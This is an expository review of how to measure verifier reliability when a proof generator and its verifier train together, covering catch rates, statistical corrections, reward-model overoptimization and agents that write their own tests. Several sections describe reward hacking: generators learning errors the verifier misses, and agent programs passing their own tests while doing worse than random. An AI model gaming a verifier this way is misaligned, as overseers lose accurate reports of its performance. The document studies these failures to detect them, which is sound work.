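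As DeepSeek's generator improved, its errors became subtler and expert labeling slower. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labels.

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
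4. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Shao and colleagues don't give values for n, m and k, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose n is 16, k is 2, the verifier notices a proof's fatal flaw in 10% of its analyses, the meta-verifier always confirms the flaw, and there are no false alarms. The proof then has a 49% chance of getting the right label, a 33% chance of going to an expert or being dropped, and a 19% chance of wrongly getting a 1. With 64 analyses, the chance of a wrong 1 falls to about 0.1%.

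More analyses also mean more false alarms. If each analysis of a correct proof has a 2% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw that the meta-verifier then confirms, 64 analyses produce at least two such reports 37% of the time. Raising k guards against this, and a larger m helps if the meta-verifier's mistakes are random.

This procedure turns occasional detection into reliable labels, but raising n doesn't help with a flaw that the verifier never detects. Every analysis then reports no flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

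It also assumes that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested this with gpt-oss-120b on research-level proofs. The model ranked a good proof above a bad one with probability 0.68 when judging whole proofs, and separated serious errors from the rest with probability 0.90 when judging single alleged errors. The two figures describe different kinds of item, but the difference is large and supports Shao and colleagues' premise.

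Shao and colleagues relied entirely on these automatic labels in the last two iterations. They write that quality checks confirmed good agreement with expert judgments, but they give no agreement rate or sample size. Such a check would also need separate results for positive and negative labels, because their accuracy can differ. In one group of automatically labeled proofs in *ProofVerifier* (2026), human checkers confirmed all 14 positive labels but only about 4 of the 13 negative ones, and the group did not pass the check.

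Shao and colleagues also don't report the verifier's accuracy by iteration, and the appendix contains only prompts. They publish no catch rate on fresh samples for any iteration, so the paper doesn't show whether the verifier kept its advantage over the generator.

The results that it does report come from two kinds of grader.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house contest problems | DeepSeek's final verifier, majority of 8 analyses | Ahead of GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
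| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | DeepSeek's final verifier, majority of 32 analyses | Scores rose as the generator revised its proofs |
| 60 problems in IMO-ProofBench | Experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's IMO gold-medal system on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
| 24 problems from IMO 2025, CMO 2024 (the Chinese olympiad) and Putnam 2024 | Experts | 20 solved completely |

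The comparison on in-house problems favors DeepSeek's generator, which, unlike its rivals, was trained to satisfy versions of this verifier. The rising scores on the shortlist problems have a similar weakness, since revisions could fix the flaws the verifier detects and leave the others.

The expert grades are much stronger evidence that the generator can write correct proofs. They also provide some evidence about the verifier, because every fully solved competition problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. But experts graded only the highest-scoring proof for each problem, after a search that began with 64 proofs and could run for 16 rounds of refinement. During training, the verifier scored ordinary attempts, and its error rate on those could be quite different.

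### False acceptances in 2026 audits

Several projects in 2026 published expert checks of proofs that a verifier had accepted. In the largest, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent's verifier passed 212 solutions. Human graders reached a clear judgment on 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed, so more than two thirds of those 200 acceptances were false.

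Nobody graded the solutions the verifier rejected, so its catch rate is unknown, but the published counts show it was at most 78%. This assumes that each of the other 488 problems produced a wrong solution that the verifier rejected, so that it caught 488 of 625 errors. Any correct solution among those rejected would lower the figure.

The ceiling also depends on the definition of "correct". Of the 63 solutions without fundamental flaws, 50 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. If those count as wrong, the ceiling drops to 72%. A formal proof checker wouldn't resolve this, since it can certify a proof of the wrong statement.

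*QED* (2026) describes a system for open research problems with a much better record. With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. The result is impressive, but the sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong in the long run, it would still accept 17 correct ones in a row about one time in 20. Some of the 17 probably address related problems, which makes the effective sample even smaller. The paper reports no expert review of the 197 rejected proofs, so the verifier may have achieved this record by rejecting many correct ones.

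Kong and colleagues measured both rates on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, which experts had labeled. The last column counts a rejection only if the verifier's reasons also agreed with the expert's.

| Verifier | Correct-acceptance rate | Catch rate | Catch rate with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
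| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Every verifier has an advantage, since its two rates add up to more than 100%, but Claude Opus 4.8 accepted over 60% of the invalid proofs. In about a quarter of GPT-5.5's catches, its reason didn't match the expert's. However, the rates aren't estimates for any one generator's output. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller verifier was uncertain and dropped the easy ones, without reweighting the results. A random sample would probably contain more errors that are easy to catch.

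Part of the difference between these verifiers is strictness, which a threshold can adjust. Nie and colleagues held strictness equal by limiting false rejections to 5%, then measured the share of invalid proofs each method caught. On research-level proofs, a vote among 16 verdicts from gpt-oss-120b caught 35.9%. Their method, which searches for possible errors and then checks each one separately, caught 58.0%. They chose each threshold on the same proofs they used for the comparison, which tends to inflate the results. In a co-training run, a team could set the threshold on one round's labels and test it on the next round's. This would also show whether the limit on false rejections still held for the new generator.

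## Comparing the verifier's estimate of accuracy with the truth

Gold labels are scarce, but a training run produces thousands of verifier verdicts. The share of solutions that the verifier accepts, called the verifier-estimated accuracy q, therefore gives a running estimate of the generator's accuracy without gold labels.

### Missed errors can look like progress

With p, a and c as before, the estimate is

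q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − c).

Subtracting the true accuracy gives the inflation:

q − p = (1 − p)(1 − c) − p(1 − a).

The first term is the share of all solutions that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. Inflation is positive when false acceptances outnumber false rejections.

Suppose a generator is right half the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and catches 80% of errors. The estimate is 55%, close to the truth. The generator then learns to make errors the verifier misses, and the catch rate falls to 40%. The estimate rises to 75%, although the generator is still right only half the time.

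| | p | a | c | q | q − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Verifier misses more errors | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Generator improves, verifier unchanged | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | −0.04 |
| The two kinds of mistake cancel | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same estimate, but the generator has learned nothing in one and gained 29 points in the other. Only gold labels can distinguish them.

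Gold labels on a random sample are enough to estimate p, and p and q together put a ceiling on the catch rate. The verifier can't catch more errors than the number of solutions it rejects, so

c ≤ (1 − q)/(1 − p).

In the second row, the verifier rejects 25 of every 100 solutions, but 50 are wrong, so it catches at most half of the errors. Calculating this limit doesn't require matching individual verdicts to labels.

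### Zero inflation doesn't mean the verifier works

In the last row of the table, the estimate is exactly right even though the verifier misses 40% of errors. Of 100 solutions, 80 are correct, and the verifier rejects 8 of those and accepts 72. It also accepts 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so it accepts 80 in total. A verifier that accepted 80% of solutions at random would do equally well by this measure, despite having no verification advantage.

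Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the accuracy at which the mistakes cancel, which in this notation is

p = (1 − c)/(2 − a − c).

Below this point the estimate is too high, and above it the estimate is too low. An unchanged verifier with a = 0.9 and c = 0.6 overestimates accuracy by 25 points when the generator is right 30% of the time, is exactly right at 80%, and underestimates by 7.5 points at 95%. The overestimate should therefore shrink as the generator improves, so this shrinkage is not evidence that the verifier is getting better.

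Growing inflation is more informative. If inflation has grown while the generator's true accuracy has held steady or risen, the verifier must be accepting a larger share of the correct solutions, a larger share of the wrong ones, or both.

### Correcting the estimate with measured error rates

If a and c are known, solving the formula for p removes the inflation:

p = (q + c − 1)/(a + c − 1).

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language models that act as judges. In the second row of the table, it gives (0.75 + 0.4 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.4 − 1) = 0.5, which is the true accuracy.

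But a team that last measured its verifier at the starting point would use c = 0.8 and get (0.75 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) ≈ 0.79. This is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.75. Dividing by a + c − 1, which is 0.7, turns a false gain of 20 points into one of 29.

Outdated rates occasionally produce an impossible answer, such as an accuracy above 100%. In this example, that would happen only if the catch rate fell below 10%, so at 40% the corrected figure still looks plausible.

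The method suits a fixed judge and a fixed collection of items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the judge, GPT-5.4, correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others. The paper explicitly assumes that error rates are constant across the whole collection, which may not be true in co-training.

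The correction also breaks down when a judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge of AI agents that carry out transactions. The judge recognized about a fifth of the failure patterns and, in one batch, reported no failures. The paper concludes that, without independent human data, a reported failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

A team that knows only that its catch rate is between 40% and 80% can still report a range for true accuracy. In the example, with a = 0.9 and q = 0.75, that range would be 50% to 79%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a similar statistical method.

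### Error rates borrowed from another model

The generator in each round is a different model, so using last round's error rates is like using rates measured on someone else's model. Fiedler (2026) tested how much harm this does in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects.

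On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts from Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, which made the wrong conclusion look even more certain. The judge's a + c − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so one set of error rates could not describe both.

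Fiedler suggests checking whether a + c − 1 differs between the models before sharing rates. This check catches the biology case but misses a failure on mathematics. There, the two models were practically tied and the difference in a + c − 1 was not statistically significant, yet the shared rates gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points.

Two unrelated models may differ more than two successive versions of one generator. But nobody had trained Gemma or Qwen against the judge. Co-training favors errors that the verifier accepts, so estimates based on outdated rates are likely to overstate progress.

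### Adding a small audit to many verdicts

An audit of the current round makes old error rates unnecessary. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small gold-labeled sample with verdicts on a much larger pool. It starts with the average verdict in the pool and adds the average error found in the sample:

estimate of p = share of the pool accepted + (share of the sample correct − share of the sample accepted).

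For example, in a pool of 10,000 solutions at the starting point in the table, the verifier accepts 5,500 (55%). A team draws 200 at random for gold labeling and, by luck, 110 (55%) are correct. The verifier accepts 99 of those and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, which is 117 of 200, or 58.5%. The estimate is the sample's accuracy plus the difference between the verifier's acceptance rates on the pool and on the sample, or 55 + (55 − 58.5) = 51.5%.

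The 200 gold labels alone would have given an accuracy of 55%, but the true accuracy is 50%. The verdicts helped because the verifier accepted more of the sample than of the pool, which suggested that the sample was better than average. The term in brackets is the negative of the inflation measured in the sample, so the same labels can be used to estimate both accuracy and inflation.

The sample has to come from the current pool and be chosen in a way that doesn't depend on earlier labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area uses a fixed scheme like this, although newer versions of the method allow adaptive labeling.

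Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction when the audit is old. In their simulation, they kept the generator's accuracy at 50% and varied its accuracy in the audit sample from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference became biased because the judge's average error depends on the generator's accuracy. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased, but the simulation kept the judge's two error rates constant. If the judge's catch rate also falls, both methods overestimate the generator's accuracy. For example, if the catch rate has dropped to 40% since the audit was done at the starting point, prediction-powered inference gives an estimate of 70% and Rogan–Gladen gives 79%, when the true accuracy is still 50%.

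### How many labels the verdicts save

Plain prediction-powered inference gives the verdicts full weight even if the verifier is poor. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight that minimizes the estimate's uncertainty, so a useless verifier's verdicts get a weight near zero. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ when verdicts are accept-or-reject and the random samples are large. They also show that, under these conditions, PPI++ is equivalent to weighting the gold labels as in an audit that samples by verdict.

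Rearranging their variance formula for a very large pool gives the fraction of gold labels saved:

saving = p(1 − p)(a + c − 1)² / (q(1 − q)).

The squared correlation between verdicts and gold labels is 49% at the starting point, so 200 gold labels used with the verdicts are as useful as almost 400 without them. After the catch rate falls to 40%, the squared correlation is 12%, and 200 labels are as useful as about 227.

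The next table gives the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for estimating accuracy from 200 gold labels and 10,000 verdicts.

| Method | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.1 | ±19.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.4 | ±7.5 |
| PPI++ | ±5.0 | ±6.5 |

The verdicts therefore save the fewest labels when the verifier has deteriorated, and in that case two of the three methods do worse than ignoring the verdicts.

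High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that a verifier will reduce the number of gold labels needed, either. In the invented pool from the previous section, the generator was right 95% of the time, and the verifier accepted 95% of correct solutions and caught 80% of errors, so about 94% of its verdicts were right. Plain prediction-powered inference would still need about 18% more gold labels than a simple count, while PPI++ would need a third fewer.

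*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites a paper whose title gives a limit, "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". By the formula, this limit applies when the verifier is right no more often than the generator and a + c is at least 1. The verifier then rejects at least as many correct solutions as wrong ones, so the saving can't exceed 50%. Verifiers are commonly in this position late in training, when the generator is right so often that accepting every solution would be more accurate than using the verifier.

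The Rogan–Gladen correction has to meet a stricter condition. Lee and colleagues work out when it does better than a simple count of the same gold labels, and for large samples the squared correlation must be above one half. To meet this condition, a verifier equally good at accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones would have to be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, met it, but GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

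Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena data, with 40 to 50 gold labels for each pair of models. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, out of a possible 100, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. But the gold labels alone would have given intervals at most 26 points wide by the ordinary formula. The judges were weak, with a + c − 1 between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts could add little information.

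All these methods estimate the generator's accuracy, and they hardly improve the estimate of the catch rate.

### Proxy reward rises while gold reward falls

Research on reward models provided the first careful measurements of an estimate diverging from the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy reward corresponds to q and the gold reward to p, although both rewards are scores, not shares.

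As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured progress by the distance d that the policy had moved from its starting point. This is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

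where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. According to this formula, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, it is back where it started and the policy has lost everything it gained.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward declined more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. This is mildly reassuring about stronger generators, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

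Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so a team can't predict the gap by extending the proxy curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they also found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. It adds that later work found the same rise and fall in training methods without a separate reward model.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

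The proxies in these experiments were frozen, but Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of retraining. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a newly trained proxy for each step. The final gold reward is then

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Over k steps, retraining adds βd log k, so each step adds less than the one before. The second step adds 0.69βd and the fourth adds 0.29βd. The prediction depends on α and β staying the same from step to step, and on the distances being additive.

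Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of this kind, and the gap narrowed but did not close, as the fourth section described. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. The gold model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, with the policy restarted from its original version each round, the gold score stayed positive even at large KL divergences.

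Restarting made a large difference. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized early and did not recover. The average gold score in rounds three and four never rose above zero. A better reward model corrected the estimate but could not undo what the policy had already learned. The same problem could arise in co-training, which usually continues from the latest generator.

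This doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' prediction, because they meant their steps to be short. Each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds lasted 6,000 training steps, long enough for the policy to overoptimize before the next proxy was ready.

Wolf and colleagues detected the renewed divergence late in each round by comparing the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. They first rescaled both to the same mean and spread, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two distributions differ. This is useful evidence, but it can't replace a direct comparison of the averages, because rescaling removes any uniform inflation. It also can't replace a check of individual responses, because the measure doesn't account for which response received which score.

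### Agents that write their own tests

When one agent writes both the solution and its tests, the estimate of accuracy can become almost unrelated to real performance. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Each model also wrote tests for its program and revised both over ten rounds, with no change to its weights. The researchers then ran the final programs in hidden episodes with altered game dynamics, such as actions that sometimes repeat.

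All 35 programs ended with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on the tests their own agents had written. In the hidden episodes, 15 of them did worse than random play. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that scored −21.0, the lowest possible result but barely below the −20.7 of random play. In the other four games, 9 of 28 programs did worse than random.

The results for two of the models show how little the agents' own scores revealed.

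| | Breakout | Pong | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.7 | −20.7 | 148.0 | 68.4 | 307.3 |
| GPT-5.5, hidden episodes | 7.4 | −21.0 | 271.8 | 0.0 | 879.0 |
| GPT-5.5, own tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, hidden episodes | 7.9 | −16.2 | 282.3 | 71.3 | 1,572.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, own tests | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

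Gemini's programs had lower scores on their own tests in every game, yet did better in every game's hidden episodes.

In one run, the curves separated over time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's Breakout program reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its pass rate on its own tests stayed close to 100%.

A test pass rate and a game score have different units, so the difference between them is not inflation in the sense of q − p. Because the dynamics were altered, some programs may also have failed under conditions that their tests were not designed to cover. But neither point explains how the pass rate could stay flat while performance more than halved and then recovered.

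Rules for writing better tests did not fix the problem. In one version of the experiment, agents could only make their tests stricter, which does not help if the tests cover the wrong situations. In another, programs had to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, each rule lowered hidden scores for four of six models.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any rule that uses only what the agent can see. The rule's rates of accepting bad edits and rejecting good ones add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence from good and bad edits. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%.

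The paper's own method compares each new program with the current one on hidden test episodes that are separate from the final evaluation. The agent learns only whether the new program passed, and the method restores the previous version if the new one clearly fails. Hidden Breakout scores rose for all six models, with Gemini's rising from 7.9 to 30.0.

Much of this gain may come from restoring old versions. In a smaller comparison with four models and equal numbers of attempts, the average Breakout score was 7.7 without this protection, 13.9 when the decision to restore was based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 when it was based on the hidden audit. The evidence that self-written tests are a poor measure of performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that a hidden audit is the best remedy.

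Keeping audit results secret also seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues revealed the audit's numerical scores to the agents, performance fell for five of the six models and stayed the same for the other. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were three runs per condition and they varied widely. The result is still a good reason to keep audit labels out of training, since an audit is itself an imperfect estimate. In one DeepSeek run, the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 after an edit, while the final evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

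## What runs with answer keys reported

When every training problem has an answer key, a program needs almost no compute to sort each verdict into one of the four outcomes from the first section. Researchers could therefore chart the catch rate and the correct-acceptance rate after every update. For the best-known runs, they charted other figures instead, some of which show more than others about whether the verifier kept its advantage.

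### How Tango's verifier came to reject everything

*RL Tango* trained a generator built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B against a verifier built on Qwen2.5-7B. The verifier first had 40 warm-up steps, so that it could follow the output format and was reasonably accurate before its scores affected the generator. The generator then had three updates for every verifier update, because the generator learned more slowly. A standard run of 200 generator steps includes about 67 verifier updates after the warm-up.

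Most early solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon rejected everything. It was unlikely to recover by itself, because the training algorithm compares the reward for each verdict with the average for several verdicts on the same solution. When every verdict is "incorrect", they all earn the same reward, apart from points for formatting, so training on a correct solution doesn't make the verifier more likely to accept it.

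Tango's remedy multiplies the result of each comparison by a weight. The weight for correct solutions is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, as is the weight for wrong ones, and both are smoothed over successive batches. If 10 of 100 solutions are correct, each correct one counts √(90/10) = 3 times as much as each wrong one, so the correct solutions together carry 25% of the total weight instead of 10%. The correction is partial, since equal shares would require a factor of nine.

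Once most solutions are correct, the same rule gives wrong solutions the larger weight, which should help prevent the opposite collapse, in which the verifier accepts everything. But the weights have to be in place from the start. They can't restore a verifier that has already collapsed, because a comparison that equals zero is still zero after weighting.

*RL Tango* describes the collapse but doesn't chart the two rates with and without the weights, so a reader can't tell how close the corrected verifier came to rejecting everything.

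### Which F1 rose

In Tango's main chart, the generator's accuracy on MATH-500 and the verifier's "outcome F1" on training data both rise. The paper does not define outcome F1. It could be the ordinary F1, with either "correct" or "wrong" as the positive class, or the harmonic mean of two accuracies that the paper reports for ProcessBench.

The choice matters if, for example, the verifier keeps accepting 90% of correct solutions and catching 60% of errors while the generator's accuracy on training problems rises from 35% to 50%.

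| Meaning of F1 | Generator right 35% of the time | Generator right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" is the positive class | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| "Wrong" is the positive class | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Harmonic mean of the two accuracies | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The generator's progress alone could add ten points under the first reading, which is the most likely. Under either of the other two, a rising curve would mean that the verifier had become better at judging the solutions it was given.

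The chart's use of training data is only a limited problem, because Tango draws new solutions from the current generator for every verifier update, and the verifier judges them before learning from them. If the F1 comes from those verdicts, as is usual in reinforcement learning, it measures performance on solutions the verifier hasn't yet trained on. The timing is also useful, since the verdicts come just after three generator updates and just before the verifier's next one. Memorized problems are unlikely to explain the rise in F1, because at 256 problems per update, the whole run would need only about 79,000 of the 455,000 problems in the training set.

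The main omission is the pair of rates used to calculate the F1. It would also have helped to run a frozen verifier on the same mathematics solutions, to show how much of the rise came from the generator.

The generator's results don't show whether the verifier kept its advantage. Tango's generator averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for the same training algorithm without a verifier, which is good evidence that the verifier's scores for individual steps were useful. But in that comparison, the answer key had a weight of at least 0.9 in the generator's training signal, and the verifier's weight fell from 0.1 to 0.001. A generator trained this way could keep improving while its verifier fell behind.

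### A task with known steps

*RL Tango* tested whether the verifier also got better at judging individual steps, using a task where a program can label every step. The generator receives a list of words and joins their last letters, one word per step. For "stone river cloud", the answer is "erd". Both models started from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The test lists did not appear in training and were slightly longer than the training lists.

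Of the four runs compared, the one with joint training produced the most accurate generator. In that run, the verifier's F1 on final verdicts rose steadily, and so did its F1 on steps, even though its reward depended only on its final verdict.

With a fixed generator, the verifier improved at first and then leveled off. *RL Tango* concludes that a verifier needs an improving generator to supply richer and more varied reasoning. That may be true, but the verifier may also have learned all it could from one generator's mistakes. In that case, leveling off would not be a failure if the generator never changes.

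With a fixed verifier, the generator made no progress for the first 20 steps because the verifier's step scores were inaccurate. It then improved as the answer key gained weight, but it finished below the fourth run, which used no verifier.

The frozen verifier's F1 shifted slightly as its generator changed, which implies that each verifier judged solutions from the generator in its own run. The jointly trained verifier may therefore have scored higher than the one trained with a fixed generator partly because its generator was better. Testing both final verifiers on solutions from both generators would have shown how much the generator mattered, and the answer keys could have supplied the labels.

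### Tango's verifier on other models' solutions

*RL Tango* also tested its final verifier on ProcessBench, whose solutions come from other models. Each score below is the harmonic mean, in percent, of the verifier's accuracies on erroneous and correct solutions. The four problem sets are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

| | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
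| Tango's verifier (7B) | 43.9 | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 45.5 | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 |

Tango's verifier did worse than Skywork's reward model on the two easier sets and much better on the two harder ones, where it also beat a model ten times its size. These results show real skill that carries over to generators it never trained against. But the verifier was tested only once, after training, so the results can't show a trend. The gain from training is also uncertain, because the verifier started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the table includes only the instruction-tuned version.

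A verifier can also score well by reaching correct verdicts through faulty reasoning, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The problem asks how many integers make an expression with logarithms a real number. The generator answered 1,000, and the verifier correctly rejected the solution. The right answer is 901, but the verifier counted 899 because it left out two valid integers. It would still receive the same correctness reward as for a flawless analysis. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier addresses this weakness, but Tango has nothing comparable.

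### PRIME: accuracy on pairs

The most informative chart in this group comes from an earlier run. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced a method called PRIME. Like Tango, it rewards the generator according to the answer key and adds finer-grained scores from a second model that trains alongside it. PRIME's second model is a reward model that scores every token (a word or piece of a word). Its score for a whole response y is

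r(y) = β log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π_φ(y) is the probability that the reward model gives to the response, π_ref(y) is the probability from a reference model that does not change, and β is 0.05. Training on the answer key's labels raises this score for correct responses and lowers it for wrong ones. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the score splits into one part per token and nobody has to label individual steps.

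Cui and colleagues tracked the reward model by measuring its accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong sample. The generator's overall accuracy doesn't affect this figure. They compared three versions of the reward model. One started as a copy of the generator's starting model and kept learning from the generator's responses. The other two started from EurusPRM, a reward model already trained on 500,000 additional responses, and only one of them kept learning.

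The frozen EurusPRM began with high accuracy, which gradually fell as the generator trained. The verifiers that kept learning became more accurate, including the copy of the starting model, which at first gave every response a score of zero.

This is stronger evidence than Tango's F1 curve that a frozen verifier falls behind and that updating it helps. The frozen model didn't change, so its decline must come from the responses it was judging, and the pairing rules out the simplest artifact. But part of the decline may come from PRIME's filtering, which drops problems that the generator gets right too often or too rarely. As the generator improves, easy problems leave the training batches and harder ones enter, so the pairs may have become harder for any verifier to judge. Each version also trained its own generator, and Cui and colleagues don't report how one version did on another's responses.

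The results are reported as curves without a table of values, so the size of the effect is hard to determine exactly. The chart's scale ends at 75%, so even the best version seems to have misjudged roughly a quarter of the pairs. It is also not stated whether the two responses in a pair answer the same problem. If they don't, some of the accuracy could come from recognizing easy problems.

Another experiment measured the reward model's accuracy on the same responses before and after its update. In standard PRIME, the generator learns from scores the reward model gives before training on those responses. In the alternative, the reward model updates first and then scores them again. Its accuracy was higher after the update, but the generator's training reward was about the same either way.

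The timing of the test matters because the figure from before the update describes fresh samples, while the later one describes responses whose labels the reward model has just learned. Part of the increase may therefore be memory, and that part plausibly would not help the generator, which already receives the same labels from the answer key.

The generators' results only partly match the accuracy curves. EurusPRM produced a better generator when it kept learning than when it was frozen, but the copy of the starting model produced a better one than either, even though it had no earlier training as a reward model. Cui and colleagues suggest that a reward model suits the current generator better if it has learned only from that generator.

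### When updating is not enough

A verifier retrained on the newest responses can still be unreliable if there are too few of them. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained agents over three iterations, each with a reward model trained on the previous agent's attempts. When that reward model was trained on only 10,000 attempts, the reward it gave on validation tasks kept rising during training while the agent's actual success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to too little data and to the agent drifting too far from the attempts the reward model was trained on. It compares the reward with the true success rate throughout, which reveals the failure but not which wrong actions the reward model rewarded.

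A team with an answer key can also use the measurement to adjust training. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) trains a generator with a critic, a model that predicts from an unfinished text whether a checker will accept the final result. At regular intervals, the algorithm measures the critic's AUC on the newest texts, which is the probability that the critic ranks a text that will pass above one that will fail. If the AUC is below a set minimum, the algorithm gives the critic extra training steps.

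AUC is a good choice for such a trigger because it doesn't depend on the share of texts that pass. But the procedure has two weaknesses. The critic may have already trained on some of those newest texts, since they enter its training data before the check. The texts also come from different prompts, so a critic that only recognizes easy prompts can still score well.

### Cooper: a steady score on the wrong test

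In Tango and PRIME, the answer key contributes directly to the generator's reward. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses only a reward model to set the generator's reward, so any wrong answer the model approves earns a reward. This 1.5-billion-parameter model, VerifyRM, receives the reference answer along with the response, so it mostly has to decide whether two answers match, which is easier than checking a solution without the answer.

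They preferred a model to a program for checking answers because programs reject too many correct ones. They tested one such program, Math-Verify, on VerifyBench, a fixed benchmark of responses with correctness labels.

| | Math-Verify accepts | Math-Verify rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 345 | 204 |
| Wrong | 15 | 534 |

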